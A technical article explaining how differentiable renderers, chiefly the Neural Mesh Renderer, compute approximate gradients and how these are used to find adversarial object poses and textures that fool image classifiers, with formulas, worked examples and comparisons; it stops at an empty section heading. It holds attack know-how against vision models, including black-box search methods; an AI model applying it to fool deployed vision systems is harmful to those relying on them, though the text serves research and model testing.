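# Differentiable renderers in attacks on image classifiers, and the Neural Mesh Renderer's use in pose attacks

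## How a classifier's error can be traced back to an object's pose

A differentiable renderer is a program that draws an image from a 3D scene and can also compute the gradient of a score on that image, which is how much the score would rise or fall if each number describing the scene changed slightly. Researchers built such programs mainly to recover 3D shapes from photographs. A smaller line of work connects them to image classifiers, neural networks that give an image a probability for each label on a fixed list, and uses the gradient to search for scenes that the classifier gets wrong.

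The search can alter an object's shape, its surface colours or the light that falls on it, or it can alter only the pose, meaning the object's position and orientation relative to the camera. An adversarial pose is one in which a classifier mislabels an otherwise unchanged object. In the best-known study of such poses, *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated school buses and fire trucks in front of a virtual camera. They computed gradients with the Neural Mesh Renderer, which Kato, Ushiku and Harada (2017) had designed in *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer* for other purposes, such as building a 3D model from a single picture.

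### Adversarial examples

Pose attacks grew out of work on adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term for inputs whose classification an attacker can switch to a label of their choosing, often with a change too small for a person to see. The usual way of finding one reuses the machinery that trains the network. During training, a loss function $J$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output back) gives the slope of that loss with respect to each of the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the slope with respect to the pixels instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a single step:

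$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction raises the loss. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, this step raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a later refinement that performs gradient descent on the input, taking many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result to keep it near the original image. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct label to produce any wrong label, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label.

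Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why gradient attacks on pixels work so well matters for pose. Suppose a classifier's score is roughly a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. If each pixel shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, the score shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel changes much. Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its effects cancel on average. A gradient is therefore very useful for attacking an image, largely because so many values have to be set correctly at once. It is less obvious that a gradient helps as much with the six numbers that describe a pose.

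### From a mesh to pixels

A pose attack moves the object rather than editing pixels directly, and the renderer produces the pixels from the new pose. The steps below are in the standard order, which *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (Perla, Zhang and Mahdavi-Amiri, 2026) still uses to describe rendering by rasterization.

The object starts as a mesh, which consists of a list of vertices (points in 3D space) and a list of triangular faces, each defined by three vertices. The 30 objects in *Strike (with) a Pose* average 9,908 triangles each.

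Next comes the pose transformation. The program rotates every vertex $v_i$ by a roll, a pitch and a yaw, then adds one translation vector $T$ to all of them:

$$v_i^{*} = R_y R_p R_r\, v_i + T$$

The pose $w$ consists of three angles and the three components of $T$. The program then projects each moved vertex onto the screen. In the simplest camera model, a vertex at $(x, y, z)$ maps to $(cx/z,\; cy/z)$ for some constant $c$, so distant objects look smaller.

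The program now has a set of flat triangles on the screen. Rasterization determines which triangle, if any, gives each pixel its colour. For each pixel, the program finds the triangles that cover its centre and keeps the one nearest the camera. If no triangle covers the centre, the pixel shows the background.

To colour the pixel, the program then expresses its position in the triangle as a weighted average of the three corners, uses those weights to look up a colour in the texture image, and scales that colour for the light. The Neural Mesh Renderer multiplies the colour by $l^a + (n^d \cdot n_j)\, l^d$, where $l^a$ and $l^d$ are the strengths of the ambient and directional light, $n^d$ is the light's direction, and $n_j$ is the direction the face points in.

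Nearly all the steps in rendering are smooth arithmetic. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) go through them in their survey, *Differentiable Rendering*, and find one exception, the choice of triangle. That choice returns an identifier, such as triangle 4,071, which does not vary smoothly.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $R(w)$ for the image that the renderer produces when the object has pose $w$ and everything else in the scene stays fixed, and $f_t$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label $t$. A targeted pose attack looks for

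$$w^{*} = \arg\max_{w}\; f_t(R(w))$$

where $t$ is a wrong label. In practice Alcorn and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L} = -\log f_t(R(w))$, which comes to the same thing. Nothing here asks for a small change. The object may turn upside down, and the result still counts, because a bus on its roof is a bus.

Gradient descent needs the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to each of the six pose numbers. Loper and Black (2014), in *OpenDR*, made the derivation manageable by treating the screen positions of the vertices as a halfway point. With $I_j$ for the colour of pixel $j$ and $u_i$ for the screen position of vertex $i$, the chain rule gives

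$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{j}\sum_{i} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_j}\cdot\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial u_i}\cdot\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial w_k}$$

The first factor, $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial I_j$, is the slope of the loss with respect to a pixel, which ordinary adversarial examples also use. Computing it by backpropagation through the classifier requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals and gradients. The factor $\partial u_i/\partial w_k$ comes from geometry. If the object slides sideways, each vertex's screen position moves at a rate of $c/z$, so a vertex twice as far away moves half as fast. The derivatives for rotations involve sines and cosines but are no harder to compute.

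The middle factor, $\partial I_j/\partial u_i$, comes from the renderer. In full, it would be an enormous table with a row for every pixel and a column for every vertex coordinate. *Modular Primitives for High-Performance Differentiable Rendering* (Laine, Hellsten and colleagues, 2020) points out that the software never has to build this table. It only has to multiply the incoming pixel slopes by the table's transpose.

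The formula omits the effect of lighting. When an object turns, light hits its faces at new angles, so a pixel's colour can change even if no edge crosses it. This change is smooth, so it can be differentiated without difficulty.

### Where the chain breaks

Consider a white triangle (colour 1) on a black background (colour 0), and a single pixel whose centre lies two units to the right of the triangle's edge. Slide the triangle to the right by a distance $t$. Until its far side goes past, the pixel's colour is

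$$I(t) = \begin{cases} 0, & t < 2 \\ 1, & t \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The derivative of the pixel's colour with respect to $t$ is zero at $t = 0$ and still zero at $t = 1.99$, when the edge almost touches the pixel's centre. At $t = 2$ the colour jumps and no derivative exists, and past that point it is zero again. Suppose the classifier's loss would fall if this pixel were brighter, so that $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial I = -0.3$. The chain rule multiplies $-0.3$ by 0, so this pixel contributes nothing to the gradient for the pose, even though a slide of two units would turn the pixel white.

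Pixels well inside the triangle also stay white as it moves. Their colour is a weighted average of three white corners, so changing the weights has no effect.

Petersen, Goldluecke and colleagues (2022) note in *GenDR* that an ordinary renderer is already formally differentiable almost everywhere. Its gradient, however, is not usable. The term "differentiable renderer" is therefore slightly misleading, because these renderers differ in providing a useful gradient, and in several of them that gradient is not the true derivative of the image.

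A real object has surface patterns and shading, so its gradient does not vanish completely. *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* (2025) splits the derivative into an interior part, which automatic differentiation handles, and a boundary part, which comes from moving edges and needs a separate method. An experiment in *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) isolates the boundary part. A bar outside the picture casts a hard-edged shadow across a patch of light on the floor. The bar starts 0.128 units to the side of its correct position, which gradient descent must recover from the image alone. With the boundary term, it returns the bar to within $10^{-4}$ units of that position in about 40 iterations. Without the term, the gradient is zero and the bar never moves. A turning bus is a milder case because its windows and lettering shift smoothly across the pixels,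 but automatic differentiation alone still misses the movement of its outline.

### Three ways round the break, and what they cost

One remedy is to build a renderer whose backward pass returns a usable gradient at edges. OpenDR, from 2014, was the first general-purpose renderer to do this, according to the 2020 survey by Kato and colleagues. Before it, vision researchers who wanted to fit a 3D face or hand to a photograph differentiated their own image models manually and could seldom reuse the work for the next problem. Loper and Black differentiated the renderer once, which made any problem that could be expressed as rendering approximately differentiable. At an edge, OpenDR estimates the effect of movement from the difference between neighbouring pixels. Loper and Black acknowledged that this was an approximation, but in practice it worked well enough for fitting a body model to depth-camera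 data. Their loss was the mismatch between a rendered image and an observed one, which a pose attack replaces with the classifier's loss while keeping the renderer.

Later differentiable renderers approximate either the gradient or the image. Some, including OpenDR and the Neural Mesh Renderer, render the exact image and use an approximate gradient in the backward pass. Others, according to Petersen and colleagues, soften the image itself, so that a triangle's edge fades out over some distance and the ordinary derivative becomes informative. This makes the image slightly inaccurate.

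A single backward pass gives the slope for every scene parameter at once, whether there are six or six million, but it takes extra computation. OpenDR needs one rendering pass for the image and three more for the derivatives. *3DSS* (2026) reports that renderers that trace light paths and treat edges rigorously are orders of magnitude slower than rasterization. Alcorn and colleagues found their ordinary renderer several orders of magnitude faster than the Neural Mesh Renderer, so cruder methods could catch up by rendering many more images.

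The crude method closest to a gradient is finite differences. Nudge one parameter up by $h/2$ and render, nudge it down by $h/2$ and render again, and compare the losses:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w_k + h/2) - \mathcal{L}(w_k - h/2)}{h}$$

The method works with any renderer and needs only the classifier's output probabilities, so it also suits a black-box attacker, who sees only the model's outputs. Each step takes two renders and two runs of the classifier per parameter, or 12 of each for six pose parameters. Alcorn and colleagues stored each angle as a cosine and a sine to avoid a false gap between 359 degrees and 0, which gave them nine parameters and 18 renders per step.

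In the one-pixel example, a nudge much smaller than two units gives the same zero as the derivative. With a whole object, the estimate is no longer zero, because some of the many pixels along the outline will flip. But Loper and Black showed that a single nudge size $h$ can be too small for some pixels and too large for others. Deliot, Heitz and Belcour (2024), in *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, choose $h$ so that vertices shift by one or two pixels on average. They also use a variant that nudges all the parameters at once in random directions, which takes only two renders however many parameters there are. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the number of parameters.

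Random search doesn't use the gradient. It draws a random pose, renders it, records the classifier's output, and keeps the best pose so far. Each trial takes one render and one run of the classifier. Trials don't use earlier results, so the search is wasteful, but it can't get stuck in a local optimum.

### Six numbers against many thousands

How these amounts of computation compare depends almost entirely on how many numbers the attacker has to set. The table lists the number of classifier runs needed for one step of central finite differences. Each run also needs a render, except when the attacker changes the image's pixels directly.

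| What the attacker changes | Numbers to set | Classifier runs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pose of one object | 6 | 12 |
| Positions of 642 mesh vertices | 1,926 | 3,852 |
| Colour image, 256 × 256 pixels | 196,608 | 393,216 |
| Colour texture, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 3,145,728 | 6,291,456 |

The simple chair scenes in Nugent and Deng's *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) render at about 870 a second on one graphics card. At that speed, the renders for one finite-difference step take about 14 milliseconds for a pose and two hours for the texture. A backward pass is therefore close to indispensable for attacking textures, but only a convenience for attacking poses. Loper and Black compared one-sided finite differences with OpenDR's own derivatives. Finite differences were 1.75 times faster with six pose parameters, but about 80 times slower when all 514 vertices of the mesh were free to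 move.

Random search scales even worse. Trying ten settings for each pose number gives a million combinations, which would take at most a long afternoon to render, while the same search over every number in the image gives 10^196,608 combinations.

Published attacks more often tackle the larger problems. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering, and counts 15 that alter texture and five that alter pose. It attributes the popularity of texture to history, since the first adversarial examples were flat images, though the arithmetic above is probably part of the reason. The five pose attacks include *Strike (with) a Pose*, although its main results came from random sampling with an ordinary, non-differentiable renderer.

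Besides the computation each step takes, an attacker must consider that a gradient is local. It gives the direction of improvement from the current pose, but reaching the pose the attacker wants may require passing through worse ones. Alcorn and colleagues observed early on that the probability of a label rises and falls many times as an object turns. Loper and Black had already noted in 2014 that random sampling is good for getting near a solution but poor for refining it, so a full method would likely use both random sampling and gradients.

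### Attackers and testers

To exploit an adversarial pose, an attacker would have to put a real object into that pose in front of someone else's camera. One advantage over other attacks is that the object needs no paint, sticker or special manufacture. But the pose is hard to control, because gravity rules out many poses and the object's pose relative to the camera keeps changing if the camera moves.

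Some attacks place a specially designed object in the scene. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), the attacker puts a cylinder or cube in a robot's workspace, and the attack succeeds if the gripper reaches for it instead of the intended target. The experimenters designed the object with white-box access to one model, then tested it on other models whose internals they had not used in the design. Researchers say that an input transfers when it was found using one model but also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker use one model's gradients to attack a system whose gradients are unavailable.

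This method suits testers better than attackers. Testers own the model, so they have white-box access, and NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. They can also use poses that an attacker couldn't arrange, because a self-driving car still has to cope with a truck that has rolled over by accident. Alcorn and colleagues presented their framework as a way to test vision models and suggested extending it to lighting, backgrounds and multiple objects.

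Nugent and Deng describe a scene with 13 to 69 parameters that set its layout, lighting, shapes and poses. They treat the trained network as a black box and search without gradients for the scenes where it performs worst, using six million queries in their single-model test. They found severe failures in leading vision models on scenes that look simple to a person.

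## The Neural Mesh Renderer and its approximate gradient

The difficult factor in the chain rule for a pose is $\partial I_j/\partial u_i$, the effect of a vertex's screen position on a pixel's colour. At an edge, its true value is either zero or undefined. The Neural Mesh Renderer replaces this value with a slope that Kato and colleagues designed by hand. It uses the slope only in the backward pass, so it produces the same images as an ordinary rasterizer.

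### The forward pass

The renderer draws an image in the standard order, but it gives each triangle its own small cube of colours, whereas many renderers wrap one flat picture around the whole object. The three weights that place a pixel between the triangle's corners also serve as coordinates in the cube, and the renderer blends the colours of the nearest cells. Kato and colleagues used four cells along each side in their texture experiments, or 64 per triangle.

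The renderer uses basic lighting without shadows, and each triangle is evenly lit because it faces a single direction. NVIDIA (2019) later published its own version of the renderer, and two details of that code affect pose work. It computes the lighting before it moves the vertices into the camera's frame, so turning the object changes its shading but moving the camera around it does not. By default, it draws the image at twice the required size and then shrinks it, which gives pixels on the outline intermediate values.

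### A straight line in place of a jump

Take one vertex and let only its horizontal screen position $x_i$ vary, with everything else frozen. Take one grey pixel $j$ outside the triangle. The vertex is at $x_0$ now. If it moved to $x_1$, an edge of the triangle would pass over the pixel's centre and the colour would jump. Write

$$\delta^x = x_1 - x_0, \qquad \delta^I = I_j(x_1) - I_j(x_0)$$

The true graph of colour against position is flat up to $x_1$ and then vertical. Kato and colleagues draw a straight line between the two points and use its slope, $\delta^I/\delta^x$, which is the colour change divided by the distance the vertex must travel. They use the line only for its slope, because rendering images with it would make the triangle's colour leak outside its edges.

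That leaves an ambiguity at $x_0$. Moving the vertex towards the pixel eventually changes the colour, but moving it the other way does nothing, so the slope is different on the two sides. Kato and colleagues settle the matter with the incoming error, $\delta^P = \partial\mathcal{L}/\partial I_j$. If $\delta^P$ is positive, the loss falls when the pixel gets darker; if it is negative, the loss falls when the pixel gets brighter. The full rule is

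$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial x_i} = \begin{cases} \delta^I/\delta^x, & \delta^P\,\delta^I < 0 \\ 0, & \delta^P\,\delta^I \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

The product $\delta^P\delta^I$ estimates how much the loss would change if the pixel changed colour, so the slope is nonzero only when the move would reduce the loss. The slope is also zero if no position of the vertex brings an edge onto the pixel. The rule for vertical movement is the same with the axes swapped.

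### A worked example, from pixel to yaw

Let the vertex sit 4.0 pixels to the right of the image centre, and suppose that an edge reaches the pixel's centre when the vertex gets to 6.5. The pixel shows a background of 0.2 and would take on the triangle's colour, 0.8. The slope is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.2}{6.5 - 4.0} = \frac{0.6}{2.5} = 0.24$$

Suppose the incoming error is $-0.5$, so the loss falls if the pixel brightens. The product $-0.5 \times 0.6$ is negative, so the slope passes the test. The gradient of the loss with respect to the vertex's position is then $-0.5 \times 0.24 = -0.12$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it moves the vertex to the right, towards the pixel.

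A pose attack needs one more factor. Let the object turn by a yaw angle $\psi$ about a vertical axis through its own centre, straight ahead of the camera. The vertex lies $X = 0.4$ to the right of that axis and $b = 1$ behind it, at a distance $Z = 10$ from the camera, and the camera constant is $c = 100$ pixels. Its screen position is $cX/Z = 4.0$, as required. Turning the object carries the vertex sideways at a rate $b$ and towards the camera at a rate $X$, which gives

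$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial \psi} = c\left(\frac{b}{Z} + \frac{X^2}{Z^2}\right) = 100\,(0.1 + 0.0016) = 10.16 \text{ pixels per radian}$$

This one pixel and vertex therefore add $-0.12 \times 10.16 \approx -1.22$ per radian, or about $-0.021$ per degree, to the gradient for yaw. The renderer sums such terms over all pixels and vertices. At this rate, the vertex would move the 2.5 pixels after about 14 degrees of yaw, and by then many other pixels would have changed too.

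Each slope is calculated as if the triangle's other corners stay still, but a rotation moves them all. This causes no problem for a single edge. Suppose the pixel is level with the middle of the edge. Moving one end by 2.5 pixels moves the middle by 1.25, which is the edge's distance from the pixel. Both ends have a slope of 0.24, so when they move together the slopes add up to 0.48. This equals $0.6/1.25$, the colour change divided by the edge's distance. The same calculation gives a slope of one half for the white triangle that stood two units short of a pixel, where the true derivative is zero.

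If the error is +$0.5$ instead, the pixel should be darker. Without the sign test, the slope of 0.24 would push the vertex left, away from a pixel that already shows the background. This would not reduce the error, so the test sets the gradient to zero.

Because of this test, the approximate gradient of a sum of losses can differ from the sum of their approximate gradients. Suppose two losses produce errors of $-0.5$ and $+0.5$ at the same pixel. If the program adds the losses first, the errors cancel and the vertex's gradient is zero. If it runs the two backward passes separately and adds the results, the vertex's gradient is $-0.12$. A true derivative would be the same both ways. So the "gradient" need not be the slope of any function, and the usual guarantee that a small enough step lowers the loss doesn't hold, since a very small step may not change any pixels.

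### Pixels inside a triangle

A pixel that the triangle already covers can lose it in two ways. The vertex might move left until one edge uncovers the pixel, or right until another edge does. Kato and colleagues compute a slope for each side, $a$ and $b$, apply the sign test to each, and add the results:

$$\frac{\partial I_j}{\partial x_i} = \left.\frac{\delta^{I^a}}{\delta^{x^a}}\right|_{\delta^P\delta^{I^a}<0} + \left.\frac{\delta^{I^b}}{\delta^{x^b}}\right|_{\delta^P\delta^{I^b}<0}$$

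A term that fails its test counts as zero. (In the published paper, Kato and colleagues print the colour change for side $a$ in one of the conditions for side $b$, apparently a slip.)

Suppose the covered pixel has colour 0.8, with 0.2 behind it, and the error is $+0.5$. The vertex can uncover the pixel by moving 1.5 to the left or 3.0 to the right. The slopes are $-0.6/-1.5 = 0.4$ and $-0.6/3.0 = -0.2$, which sum to 0.2. Multiplying by the error gives a loss gradient of 0.1, so gradient descent moves the vertex left, the shorter distance. If the two distances were equal, the slopes would cancel and the pixel would contribute nothing to the vertex's gradient, even though a move in either direction would help.

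### Occlusion, texture and light in the backward pass

The renderer checks whether the crossing point would be visible before it passes a slope to a vertex. If a surface that does not include the vertex hides that point, the slope is zero. For example, a bus's wheel gets no gradient from pixels where the bodywork would hide it.

The gradient for texture needs no approximation. A pixel's colour is a weighted average of a few texture cells, so its derivative with respect to each cell is that cell's weight, adjusted for the light. The derivatives for the strengths and direction of the light are also ordinary, as is the derivative for the change in shading when the object turns.

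### What the renderer was built for

Kato and colleagues wanted to train neural networks that contain a renderer. OpenDR already offered approximate gradients, but the 2020 survey by Kato and colleagues describes two limitations. OpenDR's filters use only neighbouring pixels, so the vertices receive gradients only from the outline. The Neural Mesh Renderer addresses this with the straight line. OpenDR's gradients also ignore whether a brighter or a darker pixel would reduce the loss, which the sign test takes into account.

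In the main experiment, Kato and colleagues trained a network on 13 categories of object to build a 3D shape from a single picture. The network moved the 642 vertices of a sphere so that the sphere's silhouettes matched the object's from known viewpoints. They scored the results by voxel IoU, which converts the true and predicted shapes into grids of small cubes and divides the volume they share by the total volume they cover. The average was 0.6016, against 0.5736 for an earlier method that predicted the cubes directly. The mesh method scored higher in 10 of the 13 categories and lower on cars, lamps and tables, whose shapes are hard to make by stretching a sphere.

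A second set of experiments changed the shapes and textures of 3D models to match the style of a painting. The loss was computed from the internal features of VGG-16, an image classifier, and its gradient passed back through the renderer to the vertices and textures. After 5,000 updates, a teapot had taken on the waves of Munch's *The Scream*. This procedure is very close to an attack, since it changes a scene to reduce a loss computed with a classifier.

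Neither experiment searched for a pose. In the reconstruction work, the viewpoints were given, the images were plain silhouettes with no texture or lighting, and the loss responded almost linearly to each pixel. The sign test multiplies the error measured at the current colour by the full change to the new colour, which estimates the change's effect on the loss well for silhouettes. The estimate is probably worse for a classifier, whose response to a pixel can be far from linear between pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8. The evidence on pose was a demonstration in which gradient descent moves a camera to match a reference image, one of the examples in a PyTorch port of Kato and colleagues' code.

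### What the gradient leaves out

The fullest account of the gaps comes from a rival. Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Rasterizer*, split the derivative of an image $I$ with respect to a mesh $M$ into three parts:

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial M} = \frac{\partial I}{\partial U}\frac{\partial U}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial I}{\partial Z}\frac{\partial Z}{\partial M} + \frac{\partial I}{\partial N}\frac{\partial N}{\partial M}$$

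$U$ stands for the vertices' screen positions, $Z$ for their depths and $N$ for the directions the faces point in. The Neural Mesh Renderer approximates the $U$ term and gets the $N$ term from its lighting. It lacks the $Z$ term, which describes how a pixel changes when one surface passes in front of another, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the renderer cannot optimise depth.

With a perspective camera, a vertex's depth does receive a gradient, because projection divides by depth, as NVIDIA's code shows, and so $U$ depends on it. In the worked example, $U$ changes by $-cX/Z^2 = -0.4$ pixels per unit of depth, so the gradient for depth is $-0.12 \times -0.4 = 0.048$. Gradient descent therefore brings the vertex closer to the camera, which moves its projection outwards, towards the pixel that needs to change. An attack can use this gradient to adjust the object's distance. The gradient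 is zero only if the vertex is at the exact centre of the image or the camera has no perspective.

The missing depth-order signal also matters less for the pose of a single rigid object than for meshes that bend or for several objects that may overlap in space. Two surfaces can swap order at a pixel without an edge crossing it only if they pass through each other, which the parts of a rigid bus never do.

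Hidden triangles are a bigger problem. Because the renderer draws an ordinary image, a triangle that does not appear in it receives no gradient. Liu and colleagues fitted the pose of a jointed model of a human body to a target image. The model's right hand was hidden at the start, and the Neural Mesh Renderer failed to move it into place. A rigid object is easier because its hidden triangles move with the visible ones, but the gradient still contains no information about the far side. If the rear of a fire truck would fool the classifier, the gradient from a frontal view would not indicate it. A more accurate gradient at the edges wouldn't help, because even the exact derivative of an ordinary image lacks this information.

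The renderer considers a vertex's movement along only one axis at a time. Moving the vertex horizontally can change only pixels in the rows its triangle already spans, and moving it vertically can change only pixels in the columns the triangle spans. A pixel that shares neither a row nor a column with the triangle therefore has no influence on the vertex's gradient, even though a diagonal move might cover that pixel.

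The last gap is that the straight-line rule assumes a triangle's colour at a pixel does not depend on where its corners are. This is true for a plain triangle, but a small shift in a textured one moves the pattern under the pixel and changes its colour smoothly, which the rule ignores. Plain automatic differentiation does the reverse, accounting for the moving pattern but missing the effect of the outline. The error is probably modest on a finely divided mesh, because neighbouring triangles have different colours and the rule for covered pixels picks up the boundaries between them. It could be serious on a bus with its windows painted across a few large panels.

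The 2020 survey describes a later renderer, DIB-R by Chen and colleagues, that closes this gap. DIB-R uses the true derivative for pixels covered by a triangle and a distance-based blend for background pixels.

### Soft Rasterizer

Liu and colleagues change the picture instead of the backward pass. Each triangle $j$ gets a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel $i$:

$$D_j^i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\delta_j^i\,\frac{d(i,j)^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

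Here $d(i,j)$ is the distance from the pixel to the triangle's nearest edge, $\delta_j^i$ is $+1$ inside the triangle and $-1$ outside, and the sigmoid is a smooth function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its value is 0.5 on the edge, close to 1 deep inside the triangle and close to 0 far outside. A larger $\sigma$ widens the blur.

The renderer then mixes the colours $C_j$ of all the triangles with the background colour $C_b$:

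$$I^i = \sum_j w_j^i C_j^i + w_b^i C_b, \qquad w_j^i = \frac{D_j^i \exp(z_j^i/\gamma)}{\sum_k D_k^i \exp(z_k^i/\gamma) + \exp(\epsilon/\gamma)}$$

The number $z_j^i$ is larger for nearer triangles, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives the background some weight, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the nearest triangle dominates. As $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ approach zero, the output approaches the ordinary rendered image. For silhouettes, Liu and colleagues use a simpler formula, $1 - \prod_j (1 - D_j^i)$, which gives the probability that at least one triangle covers the pixel.

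Everything here is smooth, so ordinary calculus supplies the missing terms. The depth-order derivative, for instance, is

$$\frac{\partial I^i}{\partial z_j^i} = \frac{w_j^i}{\gamma}\,(C_j^i - I^i)$$

If a triangle is brighter than the pixel, bringing it nearer brightens the pixel. Hidden triangles keep some weight, so they get a gradient too.

The weight each triangle gets depends on the settings $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, which are both $10^{-4}$ by default. If two triangles fully cover the same pixel and their values of $z$ differ by 0.0001, the one behind gets 27% of the weight. If they differ by 0.001, it gets less than 0.01%. With $\gamma$ raised to 0.1, it would get about a quarter of the weight even at a difference of 0.1.

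At the default blur setting $\sigma$, Soft Rasterizer's gradient fades much faster with distance from an edge than the Neural Mesh Renderer's. The Neural Mesh Renderer's slope falls off as one over the distance, so for an edge 0.05 screen units from a pixel, with a colour jump of 1, the slope for sliding the whole edge is still 20. Soft Rasterizer's value there is about $10^{-11}$, and its slope is practically zero. Liu and colleagues describe their gradient as reaching all distant vertices, which is true mathematically but requires a large $\sigma$ in practice. In the journal version, *A General Differentiable Mesh Renderer for Image-based 3D Reasoning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) say that their program skips pixels too far from a triangle to matter.

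With a large $\sigma$, the classifier receives an image of a blurred, half-transparent bus, and a pose that fools it may no longer work once the edges are sharp. The attacker would have to sharpen the image gradually during the search and check the final pose with an ordinary render.

### Fitting the pose of a cube

Liu and colleagues compared the renderers on a task close to a pose attack. A cube with coloured faces starts in a random orientation, and gradient descent rotates it to make its image match a target. The table gives the average angle between the final and correct orientations over 100 random starts and targets. In the "scheduled" runs, the older renderers used five image resolutions in turn, while Soft Rasterizer reduced its $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ in five steps. The 2020 version added the ray tracer, which estimates the true derivative at edges by sampling points along them.

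| Method | Mean error, unscheduled | Mean error, scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 126.48° | 126.48° |
| Neural Mesh Renderer | 93.40° | 80.94° |
| Edge-sampling ray tracer | 95.02° | 78.56° |
| Soft Rasterizer | 82.80° | 63.57° |

Soft Rasterizer did best, but its average error of 64 degrees still means that many runs ended far from the target. The middle two rows are more informative. The method that computes edge derivatives properly did about as well as the one that approximates them by a hand-made rule, and with 100 trials a difference of two degrees could easily be chance. So the approximate gradient does not seem to have been the main problem. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss for one case in which the Neural Mesh Renderer got stuck, and found it in a local minimum, a pose from which every small turn makes the match worse. Blurring the image flattened that minimum. If that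 case is typical, a pose search mostly needs a smoother loss or many starting points, and a more accurate gradient would help little.

The test makes gradients look better in one respect than they might in an attack on a classifier. It has a single correct answer, and the loss generally falls as the cube gets close to it, but a classifier's loss isn't guaranteed to behave this way.

The change of renderer by itself accounts for less than half of Soft Rasterizer's improvement over the Neural Mesh Renderer on the reconstruction task. Soft Rasterizer scored 0.646 against the Neural Mesh Renderer's 0.602, and Liu and colleagues credit the renderer for the improvement. But their best version also learned from colour images, which the older experiment did not use. Trained on silhouettes alone, and without the extra term that smooths the mesh, Soft Rasterizer scored 0.620, a gain of 0.018. Most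 of the remaining 0.026 came from the colour loss, though being able to use a colour loss well is arguably a merit of the renderer too.

### PyTorch3D and GenDR

Mixing every triangle into every pixel takes a lot of computation. Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, kept Soft Rasterizer's blending but let only the nearest $K$ triangles influence a pixel, with $K$ set to 10 or 50 in their speed tests. They report that this did not harm shape prediction. However, a triangle behind $K$ others gets no gradient, so the earlier problem with hidden triangles remains at greater depth.

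PyTorch3D also separates the step that finds the triangles from the step that colours the pixels. The first step returns each triangle's identity, its distance from the pixel and the pixel's position within it. Users write the second step in the deep-learning library PyTorch, where the silhouette formula takes two lines of code, and PyTorch computes the derivatives automatically.

PyTorch3D offers "hard" blending, which Ravi and colleagues describe as similar to the Neural Mesh Renderer's. The rendered images are similar, but the gradients differ. Hard blending takes the nearest triangle's colour and leaves the derivative to PyTorch, so a pattern sliding inside a triangle produces a gradient but a moving outline does not. An attacker who switched from the Neural Mesh Renderer to hard blending would exchange one gap in the gradient for another, and could not tell from the images.

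*GenDR*, by Petersen and colleagues, generalizes this approach. It lets a user replace the sigmoid with other curves that rise from 0 to 1, and the silhouette formula with other ways to combine probabilities. Soft Rasterizer and DIB-R are particular settings of this renderer. On the usual 13 object categories, the best curve on average was among the simplest, a straight ramp of fixed width, although the best choice varied a good deal with the task. Kato and colleagues used a similar ramp in 2017, but they stretched it to reach each pixel and used it only to compute the gradient, not to render the image.

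### Later changes to the gradient

"The Neural Mesh Renderer" can now refer to two different backward passes. Kato and Harada (2018) mention in a footnote to their follow-up paper, *Learning View Priors for Single-view 3D Reconstruction*, that they modified the renderer's approximate gradient. According to the 2020 survey, of which Kato is the first author, they replaced the long-range gradients with local ones similar to OpenDR's to save computation. This change reversed one of the two design decisions that had set the renderer apart.

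Liu and colleagues put the original's computation at the number of pixels times the number of triangles. For a 256 × 256 image and an object of 9,908 triangles, the average in *Strike (with) a Pose*, that is about 650 million pixel-triangle pairs.

Code exists for both versions. The first PyTorch port translates the original program, written for an older library, Chainer, and passes all of its tests. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues made a faster version by rewriting only the forward pass. dBeker's *Neural 3D Mesh Renderer v2* is a PyTorch port of the second version, which is dated 2019. A result obtained with "the Neural Mesh Renderer" may therefore depend on which version the experimenters installed. Alcorn and colleagues published their pose attack in 2018, so its gradients, which performed worse than random search, most likely came from the original straight-line rule.

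## Strike (with) a Pose: how classifiers respond to random poses

Most of Alcorn and colleagues' results come from random sampling. For this, they rendered images with ModernGL, a Python interface to the standard OpenGL graphics engine, and counted how often Google's Inception-v3 classifier named the object correctly. On ImageNet, the large photograph collection it was trained on, Inception-v3's first choice among 1,000 labels is correct 77.45% of the time.

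### Thirty objects on a grey background

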